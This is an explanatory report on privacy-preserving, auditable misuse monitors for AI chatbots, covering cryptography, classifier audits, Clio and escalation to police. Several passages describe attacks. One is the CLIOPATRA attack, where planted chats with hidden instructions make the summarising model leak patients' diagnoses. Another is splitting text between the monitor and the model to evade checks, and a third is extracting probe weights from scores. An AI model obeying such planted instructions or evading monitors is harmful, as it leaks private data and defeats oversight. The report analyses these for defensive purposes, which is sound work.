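A secure enclave keeps text private only if the chip maker is honest and nobody tampers with the machine. Cryptography can remove that dependence, because the text stays encrypted or scrambled even while software checks it. Four tools are relevant to a monitor, and they differ mainly in what each party supplies and learns.

| Tool | What each party puts in | What each party learns |
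|---|---|---|
| Private matching | One side supplies items, the other a secret list | Whether an item is on the list. The design determines which side finds out |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each party supplies secret data, or a client splits its data into random-looking shares for several servers | Only the agreed result, which goes to whichever party the protocol names |
| Homomorphic encryption | The client supplies encrypted data, the server a program such as a classifier | The server learns nothing. Whoever holds the key, normally the client, can read the result |
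| Zero-knowledge proof | The prover supplies secret data and a claim about it | The verifier learns that the claim is true and nothing else |

### How SecureDNA checks orders without seeing them

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem much like an AI provider's. Their customers' sequences are often trade secrets, and a public list of dangerous sequences would help people evade the check. SecureDNA, a free screening service from a Swiss foundation, keeps both the orders and the list private, using a method described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). The DNA maker cuts each order into short overlapping windows, some only 30 letters long, and checks every window against the list.

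Comparing ordinary hashes of the windows would not protect anyone. The windows are so short that an attacker could hash a great many candidates and see which ones matched. SecureDNA's hash therefore also depends on a secret key, *k*, which separate key servers hold. They limit how many windows a client can submit. For each window *x*:

1. The client turns *x* into a number, H(x), picks a random number *r* and sends H(x)^r to the key servers. The random exponent hides the window.
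2. The key servers raise this to the power *k* and return H(x)^(rk).
3. The client cancels out *r*, which leaves H(x)^k.
4. The client sends H(x)^k to a database that holds the same kind of value for every hazard. The database reports whether it has a match.

A small example shows that this works. Suppose we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, and H(x) is 4, *r* is 3 and *k* is 5. The client sends 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. The servers return 18⁵, which leaves 3. In this system, raising to the power 4 undoes raising to the power 3, so the client calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. That is also the remainder of 4⁵. The client now has the keyed value without knowing the 5, and the servers never saw the 4. (The real system uses numbers far too large for anyone to work backwards.)

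The key servers learn nothing about the order. The client learns whether the order contains a hazard. The database learns the order's length, any matches, and possibly that two customers ordered the same piece of DNA.

Anyone who stole *k* could test unlimited guesses, so SecureDNA splits it among several servers using threshold secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The first server gets f(1) = 10 and the second gets f(2) = 13. The 10 alone doesn't reveal the secret, which would be 9 if the slope were 1 and 2 if the slope were 8. Two shares determine the line. The slope is 13 − 10 = 3, so the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. Real systems again work with remainders, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with too few shares. They can also use curves instead of lines to require three or more shares.

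The servers can use the key without reassembling it. In the example, 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. If the client sends a blinded value *X*, the first server can return *X*²⁰ and the second *X*⁻¹³, and the client multiplies the two to get *X*⁷.

Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made in the world for five years. They tested the system on real orders totalling more than 67 million letters. It would have refused 0.41% of the genes, and every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that private matching works well when the hazards have a fixed form.

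### Apple's threshold of 30 photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known child abuse images in users' online photo libraries by combining private matching with threshold secret sharing. Under the plan, described in Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the phone would compute a photo's "NeuralHash" before uploading it. This is a code that stays the same if someone crops the picture or turns it black and white. The phone would then use private set intersection, the standard form of private matching, to compare the code with a scrambled list of known abuse images. The comparison would not reveal to the phone whether the photo matched.

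Each photo would go to Apple with a two-layer encrypted "safety voucher". A match would let Apple's servers decrypt the outer layer and give them one share of the key to the inner layer. Apple could not decrypt the inner layers until an account reached a threshold number of matches. The phone would also mix in dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches below the threshold. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report confirmed cases to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children.

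Apple (2021) explained its initial threshold of 30 in a separate security review. The company had found three false matches among 100 million ordinary photos, but assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average. If a single match were enough to flag an account, about 63% of libraries that size would be wrongly flagged. With a threshold of 30, the chance is below one in 10³² if false matches are independent. They may not be, since a burst of nearly identical photos could all match the same entry. Apple promised only that fewer than one account in a trillion would be wrongly flagged.

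People can also create false matches deliberately. Within 48 hours of the publication of NeuralHash's code, people had produced harmless-looking pictures that had the same hash as other images. Apple's answer, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, was to run a second, independent hash before any person looked at the photos.

Most of the dispute was about the list, and the cryptography drew little criticism. Apple published favourable assessments by outside cryptographers. One of these, Pinkas's *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, describes the techniques as well established and well tested.

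### Could the list be widened?

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, fourteen security researchers argued against Apple's plan and against scanning on users' devices in general (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that a scanner that works from a list will search for whatever someone puts on it. Governments can order a company to add entries, and they argued that the EU, the UK and Australia already had laws that would let them do so. Since the list has to stay secret, users would not see the addition. Only policy would then prevent a search for abuse images from becoming a search for banned political material. In 2009 China required every new PC to carry Green Dam, a program that was supposed to filter pornography but also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities.

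Abelson and colleagues also objected that a scanner on the device could search files the owner never meant to share, and that attackers could take the software apart to learn how to evade it.

Apple had responded to some of these criticisms before the paper appeared. Its list would include only entries supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. Every user worldwide would get the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of it so that auditors could check for additions. Staff would review matches before reporting anyone. NeuralHash could recognise only copies of particular pictures, so nobody could use it to search for pictures of a given subject.

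These safeguards would have made it hard for one government to add something secretly. They would have offered less protection against two governments acting together, and hardly any against a law openly ordering Apple to drop the two-country rule. Apple wrote that rule and distributes the software, so it could have changed both.

Apple delayed the launch and then gave up the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In August 2023 a campaign group, the Heat Initiative, asked Apple to reconsider, arguing that the design had shown privacy and child safety could coexist and could have removed millions of abuse images. Apple (2023) replied that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings. It asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity, and warned that building it for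 one government could lead to demands from others. Apple's own security review of the plan had tried to answer the same argument.

SecureDNA's list is also secret and changeable, and its staff update it daily. Yet the cryptographer Ronald Rivest co-wrote both the SecureDNA paper and *Bugs in our Pockets*. The two positions are compatible because a list of DNA windows can only match DNA. Someone might abuse the list by adding a competitor's patented gene, but nobody could use it to find dissidents. A list of phrases for a chatbot would not have that limit.

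The objection to searching private devices is weaker for ordinary chatbots, since the user has already sent the text to the provider. But it still applies to services that promise the provider can't read the text. Abelson and colleagues treat any space meant to be private as part of the user's device, wherever the computing happens.

### Why matching is not enough for language

SecureDNA handles small changes by listing variants in advance. A window of 42 letters has only 126 single-letter mutations, so the database can include them all. Language has far more variants. If each word of a ten-word request has five possible wordings, there are almost ten million versions, not counting translations or changes in word order. Most dangerous requests also have no earlier copy to put on a list, and the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

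Word lists are too crude to screen for catastrophic misuse. Abelson and colleagues note that Europol searched texts for about 5,000 terms connected with drugs and guns, and that such a list on everybody's phone would flag hunters and writers. A monitor for catastrophic misuse has to judge what an exchange means, so it needs a classifier, and running a classifier on encrypted text takes much more computation than matching.

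The overhead of multi-party computation comes from steps that require servers to exchange messages. Suppose a classifier has to multiply a secret 6 by a weight of 2. The client splits the 6 into 41 and −35 and gives one number to each of two servers. The servers double their numbers to 82 and −70, which add up to 12, the right answer. Neither server receives the 6, and they don't need to communicate. But if the classifier then has to check whether the result is above 10, neither server can do this with its own number alone, so they have to exchange messages. A language model has huge numbers of such steps.

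*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) reports that encryption shifts most of the resource use from multiplication by the model's weights to the non-linear steps between those multiplications. In earlier systems for classifying images, the secure comparisons alone took between one and a little over two minutes, according to *SecONNds* (2025).

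### The measured cost of encrypted models

Homomorphic encryption is still extremely slow for language models. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, with the whole process encrypted on one Nvidia H100. Reading the prompt took 4,630 seconds, or about 77 minutes. Each token of the answer took another 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before improvements. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that with longer texts, the encrypted data soon outgrows the memory of a single GPU, and that sending even one token between GPUs means sending several large encrypted blocks. It concluded in April that no existing system could run encrypted language models at scale.

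Combining homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation helps, but not nearly enough to check every exchange. *EncFormer* (2026) reports that its combined system was roughly 30,000 times slower than ordinary computing. BERT-base, a small model that developers often use for classification, takes about 4.5 milliseconds to run without protection, so at that ratio a protected run would take more than two minutes.

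Specialised designs are much faster. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a system for a model that reads genetic sequences. The system processed 1,024 tokens in 5.03 seconds, 3.8 times as long as without protection. Standard homomorphic encryption would have needed at least 49 seconds on an ordinary processor for one token in one of the model's component networks. But CipherGenome is interactive, so the client must take part throughout the computation. This suits a hospital that wants its own data analysed, but is much less suitable for checking someone who may be trying to cheat.

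Another way to reduce communication is to keep less information secret. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a small model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. When the drug, the protein and the model's weights were all secret and the servers used an older comparison method, they needed 1,727 rounds of messages and 481 megabytes per sample. Keeping only the drug secret, redesigning the model to need fewer comparisons and using a newer method for the rest reduced this to 37 rounds and about half a megabyte. If each round took 4 milliseconds, the wait for messages would fall from about 7 seconds to 0.15. A small monitor could probably achieve similar reductions if its owner let the servers see the classifier's weights.

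A linear probe should need even less computation. It takes one weighted sum and one comparison with a threshold, while the slimmed-down drug model still needs 12,624 comparisons per sample. None of these papers timed a probe, but it should run much faster than a full language model.

Encrypting the probe has limited use because the probe reads the main model's activations. If the provider runs the main model on readable text, it already has everything that encrypting the probe would hide. If it encrypts the main model too, each exchange takes as long as running the full model under encryption.

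Encrypting only the probe makes more sense between a provider and an outside body. A government laboratory might have a probe for a newly discovered danger and not want to reveal what the probe detects. The provider would supply the activations and the laboratory would supply the weights. A multi-party computation would then give the verdict to an agreed party. The protocol should release only "yes" or "no", because a provider that received exact scores could use about 1,001 of them to work out a probe with 1,000 weights by solving simultaneous equations.

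### Who learns the result, and dishonest clients

With homomorphic encryption, the result is encrypted under the same key as the question. If the biologist in Munich holds that key, only she can read her risk score, and the provider would have to rely on her to report herself. If the provider holds the key, it can decrypt her question as well as the score. Several independent bodies could hold shares of the key and agree to decrypt only verdicts, but they would have to be available for every exchange.

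The provider could still block an answer without learning the classifier's verdict. Its server would multiply the encrypted answer by an encrypted 1 if the classifier found the exchange harmless, or by an encrypted 0 if it found the exchange harmful, so an attacker would get a blank. The main model would also have to run under encryption, which keeps this from being the most private form of blocking available.

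Many protocols also assume that everyone is "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the steps but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. *FuseFSS* (2026), a system for running language models across two servers, is proven secure only under that assumption. The assumption may be reasonable for two servers that belong to well-known rival companies, but not for an attacker. If the monitor and the model receive their text separately, an attacker can ask the model about a pathogen and send the monitor a question about gardening, and the encryption that protects honest users would hide the mismatch.

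SecureDNA mostly avoids this problem because Baum and colleagues assume that a DNA maker wants to avoid producing hazards. A maker that doesn't care can skip the check. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) notes that a malicious customer could order from a laboratory that does not screen, or buy a DNA-making machine for less than $50,000.

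They also found a weakness in how the system checked identities, which an attacker could exploit without breaking the cryptography. The key servers and the database could not reliably verify who was contacting them. An attacker who tricked an honest DNA maker into connecting to a corrupted server could pose as that maker, get around the query limits and test guesses against the secret list. SecureDNA has since fixed this, but any provider that adopted such a system would also have to verify identities correctly.

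Zero-knowledge proofs can catch some cheating. Baum and colleagues suggest using them to show that a key server has raised a number to the correct power. A client could similarly prove that it sent the same hidden text to the monitor and the model. Proving a simple calculation is practical, but proving that someone ran a whole language model correctly is much harder.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) offers a less compute-intensive check on whether a server ran the model it claimed to. For Llama 2 13B, it added 0.97% to a ten-second computation on the server's side and 0.12% on the checker's. This check does not by itself hide the text or the weights, so its low overhead does not apply to a zero-knowledge proof.

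### What providers could use now

Private matching is ready to use on any data with a fixed form. A provider could check the DNA sequences in its exchanges against a service like SecureDNA without disclosing a customer's research. This would catch known hazards and their predicted variants, though Baum and colleagues expect AI-designed proteins to make this kind of screening less effective over time. Private matching could also help detect attacks that span several customers. If someone used stolen credentials from both the Munich company and the hospital in Lyon, it could reveal that the same network address appeared in both sets of records without either customer showing the other its logs.

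Threshold secret sharing is equally mature. A provider could use it to split an emergency key or, as with Apple's vouchers, to make an account's records readable only after a set number of flags. But repeated flags on a microbiologist are far from independent, so a threshold would protect her much less than Apple's arithmetic suggests.

Multi-party computation is practical for small calculations between organisations that don't trust each other, perhaps including a secret probe, and zero-knowledge proofs are practical for narrow claims about hashes and keys. Neither these methods nor homomorphic encryption can yet match an enclave for judging the meaning of every exchange. An enclave slows the model by a few per cent, while homomorphic encryption can turn milliseconds into minutes.

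## How outsiders can check what the monitor looks for

Users mostly have to trust a provider's promise that its monitor looks only for mass harm. The provider keeps the detailed rules and the classifier's weights secret so that attackers can't study them. But the same secrecy would hide a classifier that looked for union organisers or asylum seekers, and neither the company in Munich nor a German regulator could tell the difference.

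Outsiders have five partial checks, none of which requires the provider to publish the classifier:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment: the provider publishes a fingerprint of the classifier | That the provider can't later pass off a different file as the one it committed to | What the classifier looks for, and whether it is in use |
| Attestation: secure hardware signs the fingerprint of what it is running | That this version is in use | What the classifier looks for |
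| Public log of every version | When the classifier changed | What changed in it |
| An auditor's test prompts | How often the classifier flags particular subjects | Subjects that nobody tested |
| Counts of flags by category | How much the monitor flags under each heading | Whether the counts and the labels are right |

### Commitments and public logs

A cryptographic commitment lets a provider fix the contents of a classifier file without revealing them. The provider adds a long random number to the file, computes a hash of the two together and publishes only the hash. If an auditor or a court later obtains the file and the number, it can recompute the hash and confirm that the provider had committed to this file. The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses about the contents against the hash, which matters most for short texts such as a list of categories.

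The commitment has to cover everything that determines what the monitor flags. Lowering a threshold makes a classifier flag more content without changing its weights. If the classifier is a language model working from written instructions, as some of Anthropic's are, an employee can change what it flags by editing one sentence. The provider should commit to the weights, instructions, thresholds and labels, along with the code that routes each flag.

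A public log lists each new version with its date, fingerprint and preferably its categories in plain words. Each entry also contains a hash of the one before, so anyone with a copy of the latest entry would notice if the provider rewrote an old one. Several independent organisations need to keep copies of the log and compare them, because a dishonest provider might show one log to Germany and another to everyone else. The user's software could then refuse to send anything to an enclave whose classifier was not in the log.

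Outsiders can learn fairly little from fingerprints alone. The log would have shown a new fingerprint when Anthropic narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, but it would also have shown one if the company had widened it. Listing the categories is more useful, because the classifier for frontier AI development, which Anthropic left out of its launch announcement, would have needed its own line in the log on launch day.

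### Testing a secret classifier with secret questions

The simplest way to prove that a monitor ran is to use one whose code anyone can read. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an open-source monitor in an enclave alongside a developer's private AI agent. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the monitor's code and a hash of the question and answer. Running in the enclave made the monitor and the agent about a third slower on average, and signing took another tenth of a second. The user's check detected every change the researchers made to the monitor's code, the signed statement or the answer.

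This approach suits a developer who wants to show that a customer-service agent has a standard filter. It is poorly suited to a weapons classifier because, as Jin and colleagues warn, anyone can practise jailbreaks against an open-source monitor.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for cases where neither side wants to show the other its material:

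1. The auditor encrypts its test code and test questions and loads them into a fresh enclave.
2. The provider encrypts its model and loads it into the same enclave.
3. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single overall result.
4. It signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a log.
5. When a user connects later, the enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the hash in the log, and stops if it doesn't.

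The provider can't train its model to pass the audit because it never sees the questions. It also can't submit a well-behaved model and run a different one afterwards. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small general-purpose language model on standard benchmarks, but the same steps should work for a classifier.

The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues processed 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. At those rates, testing a classifier on 10,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each would cost $290 and occupy one machine for a month. That is acceptable if the auditor repeats the test only when the classifier changes, but a provider fixing a live jailbreak could not wait a month. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

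The parties have to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon. They could repeat the audit on other vendors' hardware to guard against a forged result, but then a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the classifier. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a vendor, though they are probably practical only for a classifier as small as a probe.

### Choosing the test prompts

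An auditor needs one set of prompts about weapons, which the monitor should flag, and another about subjects it is not allowed to look for, such as tax evasion, immigration status, labour organising and criticism of a government.

Suppose the auditor runs *n* off-limits exchanges through the classifier and it flags none of them. If its true flag rate on such material is *f*, the chance of that result is

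(1 − f)ⁿ

If an auditor tests *n* exchanges of one kind and none is flagged, the auditor can be 95% confident that the classifier flags fewer than about 3/*n* of such exchanges. For 3,000 exchanges, that is one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 0.05%, the share of all traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, would take about 6,000 exchanges without a flag.

The auditor should also ask for the classifier's scores, not just its flags. A classifier that scores strike planning at 0.6 and gardening at 0.01 can distinguish them, even if it flags neither because the threshold is 0.9. The provider could start flagging strike planning just by lowering the threshold below 0.6.

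This arithmetic applies only to material like the sample. If a provider had trained its classifier to flag the name of one dissident group, a test using thousands of general political prompts would probably miss it. To detect this, an auditor would need to read the written rules and the training data, which no provider is likely to allow without a strict duty of confidentiality.

### Clio and the study of real conversations

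Test prompts are invented, so they can't show what a monitor flags in real use. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study real conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups summaries with similar meanings and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. Analysts see only the descriptions and statistics about the groups.

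To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues gave it 19,476 invented chats whose subjects they already knew. Clio placed 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. It had a model rate how concerning each group of conversations was, then compared those ratings with how often the classifiers flagged conversations in the group. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, Anthropic found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged conversations in which people asked for help with their CVs or discussed the combat statistics of their Dungeons & Dragons characters.

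To check the monitor's scope, an outside body could group everything flagged in a month by subject and publish the list of subjects. If the biology flags included a group about organising strikes, the provider would have to explain why.

Clio has also detected coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators removed the accounts after finding that they were working together. Other cases involved sexual role-play from a shared template and the resale of access to Claude. None of these cases involved weapons, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

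When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off much of the privacy protection. It keeps small groups and descriptions that contain private information in the output, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. That is reasonable if the aim is to ban someone, but the privacy results for the research version can't be used to reassure people about the safety version.

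### An attack with planted conversations

Even the research version can leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical ones. Their attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants the diagnosis. He plants 49 chats that resemble the patient's and contain hidden instructions to repeat the diagnosis in the group's description. If Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 chats, his group survives only when the patient's chat joins it. The attacker can therefore use the minimum size, which is meant to protect the patient, to confirm that he has found the right person.

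When Claude models ran the system on about 1,000 chats, the best version of the attack identified the disease for 39 of 100 patients, compared with 22 for a model that guessed from the known details. A more cautious version named a disease for 17 patients and was right every time. With another company's models, the cautious version named a disease for 65 patients and was almost always right. In another experiment, the model meant to catch private information approved all 163 descriptions that revealed a diagnosis.

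The attack became much weaker as the dataset grew. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it worked on 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

Anthropic, which has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, disputes that the attack is practical. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a privacy audit in which a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data that the company was about to publish. The team identified nobody, although it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged them possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It announces the sampling period only after a study, and planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review.

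Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn of a study's design beforehand. They add that malicious actors reportedly already send Claude enormous numbers of conversations.

Anthropic has the better argument about attacks on a particular person. If a study samples 1% of conversations, a given conversation has a 99% chance of being left out, however many chats the attacker plants. The argument is weaker if the attacker would accept any one of a thousand patients as a target. The audit doesn't settle this either, because the team examined finished descriptions from a sample that probably nobody had tampered with.

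### What differential privacy rules out

Google researchers have built a similar system with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that adds random noise when it forms the groups, when it counts them and when it picks each group's most common keywords from a fixed list. The model that writes the descriptions sees only those keywords. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies the method to image requests from Google's users.

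The guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any published result can depend on one record. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes the Munich biologist's conversation. For any possible outcome, the system must satisfy

P(outcome with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values give more privacy. (Many systems, including Urania, also allow a tiny extra probability, δ, which is left out here.)

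Now let the outcome be an alarm. If the alarm sounds with probability α when a person's record is absent, it can sound with probability at most e^ε × α when the record is present. For ε = 1 and α = 0.001, that is

2.718 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0027

A monitor with this guarantee and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would therefore miss a lone attacker at least 99.7% of the time. A better classifier would not help, because the guarantee limits every method. To catch the attacker 95% of the time at the same false alarm rate, ε would have to be at least ln(950), or about 6.9. That ε would also allow a single innocent conversation to make an outcome 950 times as likely.

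Urania treats each conversation as a separate record, so someone who has several is less protected. With five conversations, the factor rises from e to e⁵, or about 148, and the probability of an alarm could be as high as about 15%. This would help catch an attacker who has many conversations, but it would equally expose a microbiologist who has as many.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. At ε = 25, the share of its disease guesses that were correct fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. The formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection at that setting, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion. The noise still protected patients in practice, though much less at ε = 50. They also report that even weak privacy settings make Urania's summaries noticeably less useful.

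### Publishing counts of flags

Differential privacy works much better for public reports, because a total hardly depends on any one person. If a provider counts each user at most once and adds noise with ε = 1, the published figure will be within 3 of the true one about 95% of the time. If 500 German users set off the biology classifier in a month, the published figure might be 498. If one user in Luxembourg set off the nuclear classifier, readers couldn't tell whether the true figure was one or zero.

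Each additional report weakens the privacy guarantee because the values of ε add up. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 give a yearly total of 12. To keep the yearly total at 1, the provider would need to add twelve times as much noise to each report. Most figures would then be within about 36 of the true value, so a total of 500 would still be informative.

A useful report would give the number of flags that led to a weaker answer, a human review, a ban or a report to the police, and the number that reviewers judged to be wrong. A provider could leave an embarrassing category out of a report that it compiled itself, so the enclave that runs the monitor should count the flags and sign the totals.

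Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) provides related information, though not a count of the monitor's flags. It announced that teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had each used the renamed Clio to study roughly 250,000 conversations. Some of the resulting groups of conversations described violations of Anthropic's rules. The company published most of these groups but withheld or edited those that explained how users had got round its safeguards. The withheld or edited groups made up less than 5% of the total in each study.

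The labels can also overstate harm. Anthropic warned the researchers that its descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to the model slightly favour clear descriptions of harm. A model required to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when the conversation is harmless. Published counts of misuse would have the same weakness if a model did the labelling.

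### Who does the auditing

A provider could pass every cryptographic check with a bad classifier. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the signatures were valid throughout, but the open-source monitor Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, and only 59% of its "unsafe" verdicts were correct. A competent person with no stake in the result therefore has to evaluate the classifier itself, and needs access to it to do so.

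Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent firms do this work with deep access to companies' confidential material. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited. Companies could not seek out a lenient auditor. Of the proposal's four levels of assurance, the best current practice reaches only the first. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two infeasible for now.

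They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Logged fingerprints would make this easy for a classifier, because each finding would apply to one version and expire when the next version replaced it.

Their proposal lists four kinds of risk for auditors to examine: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. To cover scope, it would need to add the risk that a monitor looks for too much. An auditor hired to assess misuse would naturally ask whether the classifiers miss attacks, and might even recommend broader classifiers.

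Companies don't always use the oversight they already have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not done so. Attestation could also have exposed early that the filters were off, if the contractors' software had been set to connect only after receiving a signed statement that they were running.

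### A later government

Civil libertarians can still object that all of this binds only today's provider. A future government could order the company to add a category to what the monitor looks for, and the monitor, reviewers and reporting channel would already be in place. Abelson and colleagues raised the same problem with Apple's photo scanner. Ansari reached a similar conclusion on technical grounds, finding none of the twenty mechanisms in his survey adequate when a highly capable state was itself running the model.

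A government that wanted to search ordinary chatbot conversations for other subjects would hardly need the weapons monitor, because most providers already process conversations as readable text and training a classifier on a new subject takes weeks. This argument is much weaker for services that run in enclaves, where the monitor may be the only software that examines users' text for wrongdoing.

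Public logs make it harder for a government to secretly expand what the monitor looks for. To add a category, the government would have to let it appear in the log, order the provider to lie about it, or order the provider to stop publishing the log, which users would notice. But this protection depends on users' devices rejecting classifiers that aren't in the log, and the provider usually writes the software that checks. A law could force the provider to remove the check and forbid it to explain why.

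Logs would probably help most against informal pressure, where no law bars the company from speaking. de Mello Barreto cites Mark Zuckerberg's regret that Meta gave in to officials who wanted content removed during the pandemic, and expects AI companies to over-comply similarly if the legal limits are unclear. He suggests that a monitoring law could require companies to delete the data after a fixed period and let users sue if someone improperly accessed or shared theirs. Users would have to know about the violation before they could sue, and a log of classifier versions wouldn't show it, so the law would also need to require the company to notify people whose conversations someone had read.

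## What happens after a flag

A flag can lead to a refused answer, a review by the provider's staff, a suspended account, a warning to other providers or a report to the police. A mistake harms the user more at each step, from the nuisance of a refused answer to a possible arrest after a police report. Reporting users to the police became a public issue in 2026 because of cases involving shootings and personal threats, not weapons of mass destruction.

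### From refusal to police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems search for violations, and trained staff read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria.

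Anthropic has published two standards for telling the police, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, covers serious harm to people or property. Its report on government requests uses a narrower test for emergency disclosures, "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person".

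| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | The request could "meaningfully enable violence" | A classifier's score passes its threshold |
| Human review | Automated systems flag an account or conversation | The flagged content is severe enough, according to a Florida arrest report |
| Suspension | Reviewers find an offence that merits a ban | Investigators find misuse, and may ban a whole group of accounts |
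| Warning to other providers | No such step in its description of the process | Publishes some cases in its threat reports |
| Report to the police | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | A good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property |

OpenAI's requirement that violence be imminent suits a shooting better than a weapons project. Someone who spends a year learning to grow a pathogen may pose no imminent risk until the last few weeks. OpenAI calls its criteria flexible, since a user may never mention a target, means or date, but it still looks for imminent violence. Anthropic's privacy policy fits a slow project better because it doesn't require harm to be imminent, but it also covers damage to property, which includes much ordinary crime. A rule that dropped the imminence requirement only for weapons of mass destruction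 would fit catastrophic misuse better than either.

OpenAI also can't on its own apply this test to customers with zero data retention. It receives only the limited signal described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), so a police report would depend on what the customer chose to share.

Warnings between providers are the least developed step. De Mello Barreto pointed out that a banned user can move to another company's model, or use several at once so that no provider sees the whole plan. He wanted a central reporting system to alert other developers. But if one provider wrongly banned a microbiologist and named them in a warning, they could lose access to every provider. Providers could reduce that risk by sharing the attacker's methods instead of a name, or by using private matching to check whether they had banned the same payment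 card.

A banned user can appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* explains that the company may notify users of its reasons and will reverse a ban if the appeal succeeds. Reversing the ban can't undo a report already made to the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT account on which Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had described scenarios of gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police because it had concluded that her activity did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

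On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she had kept using ChatGPT until that month. OpenAI told the Canadian government that she had a second account, which it found only after she was identified as the shooter.

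The ban therefore did little to stop her and may have made her harder to track. It showed her that OpenAI had noticed her, but nobody told the police, who could have visited her. OpenAI now says that when it bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect new ones.

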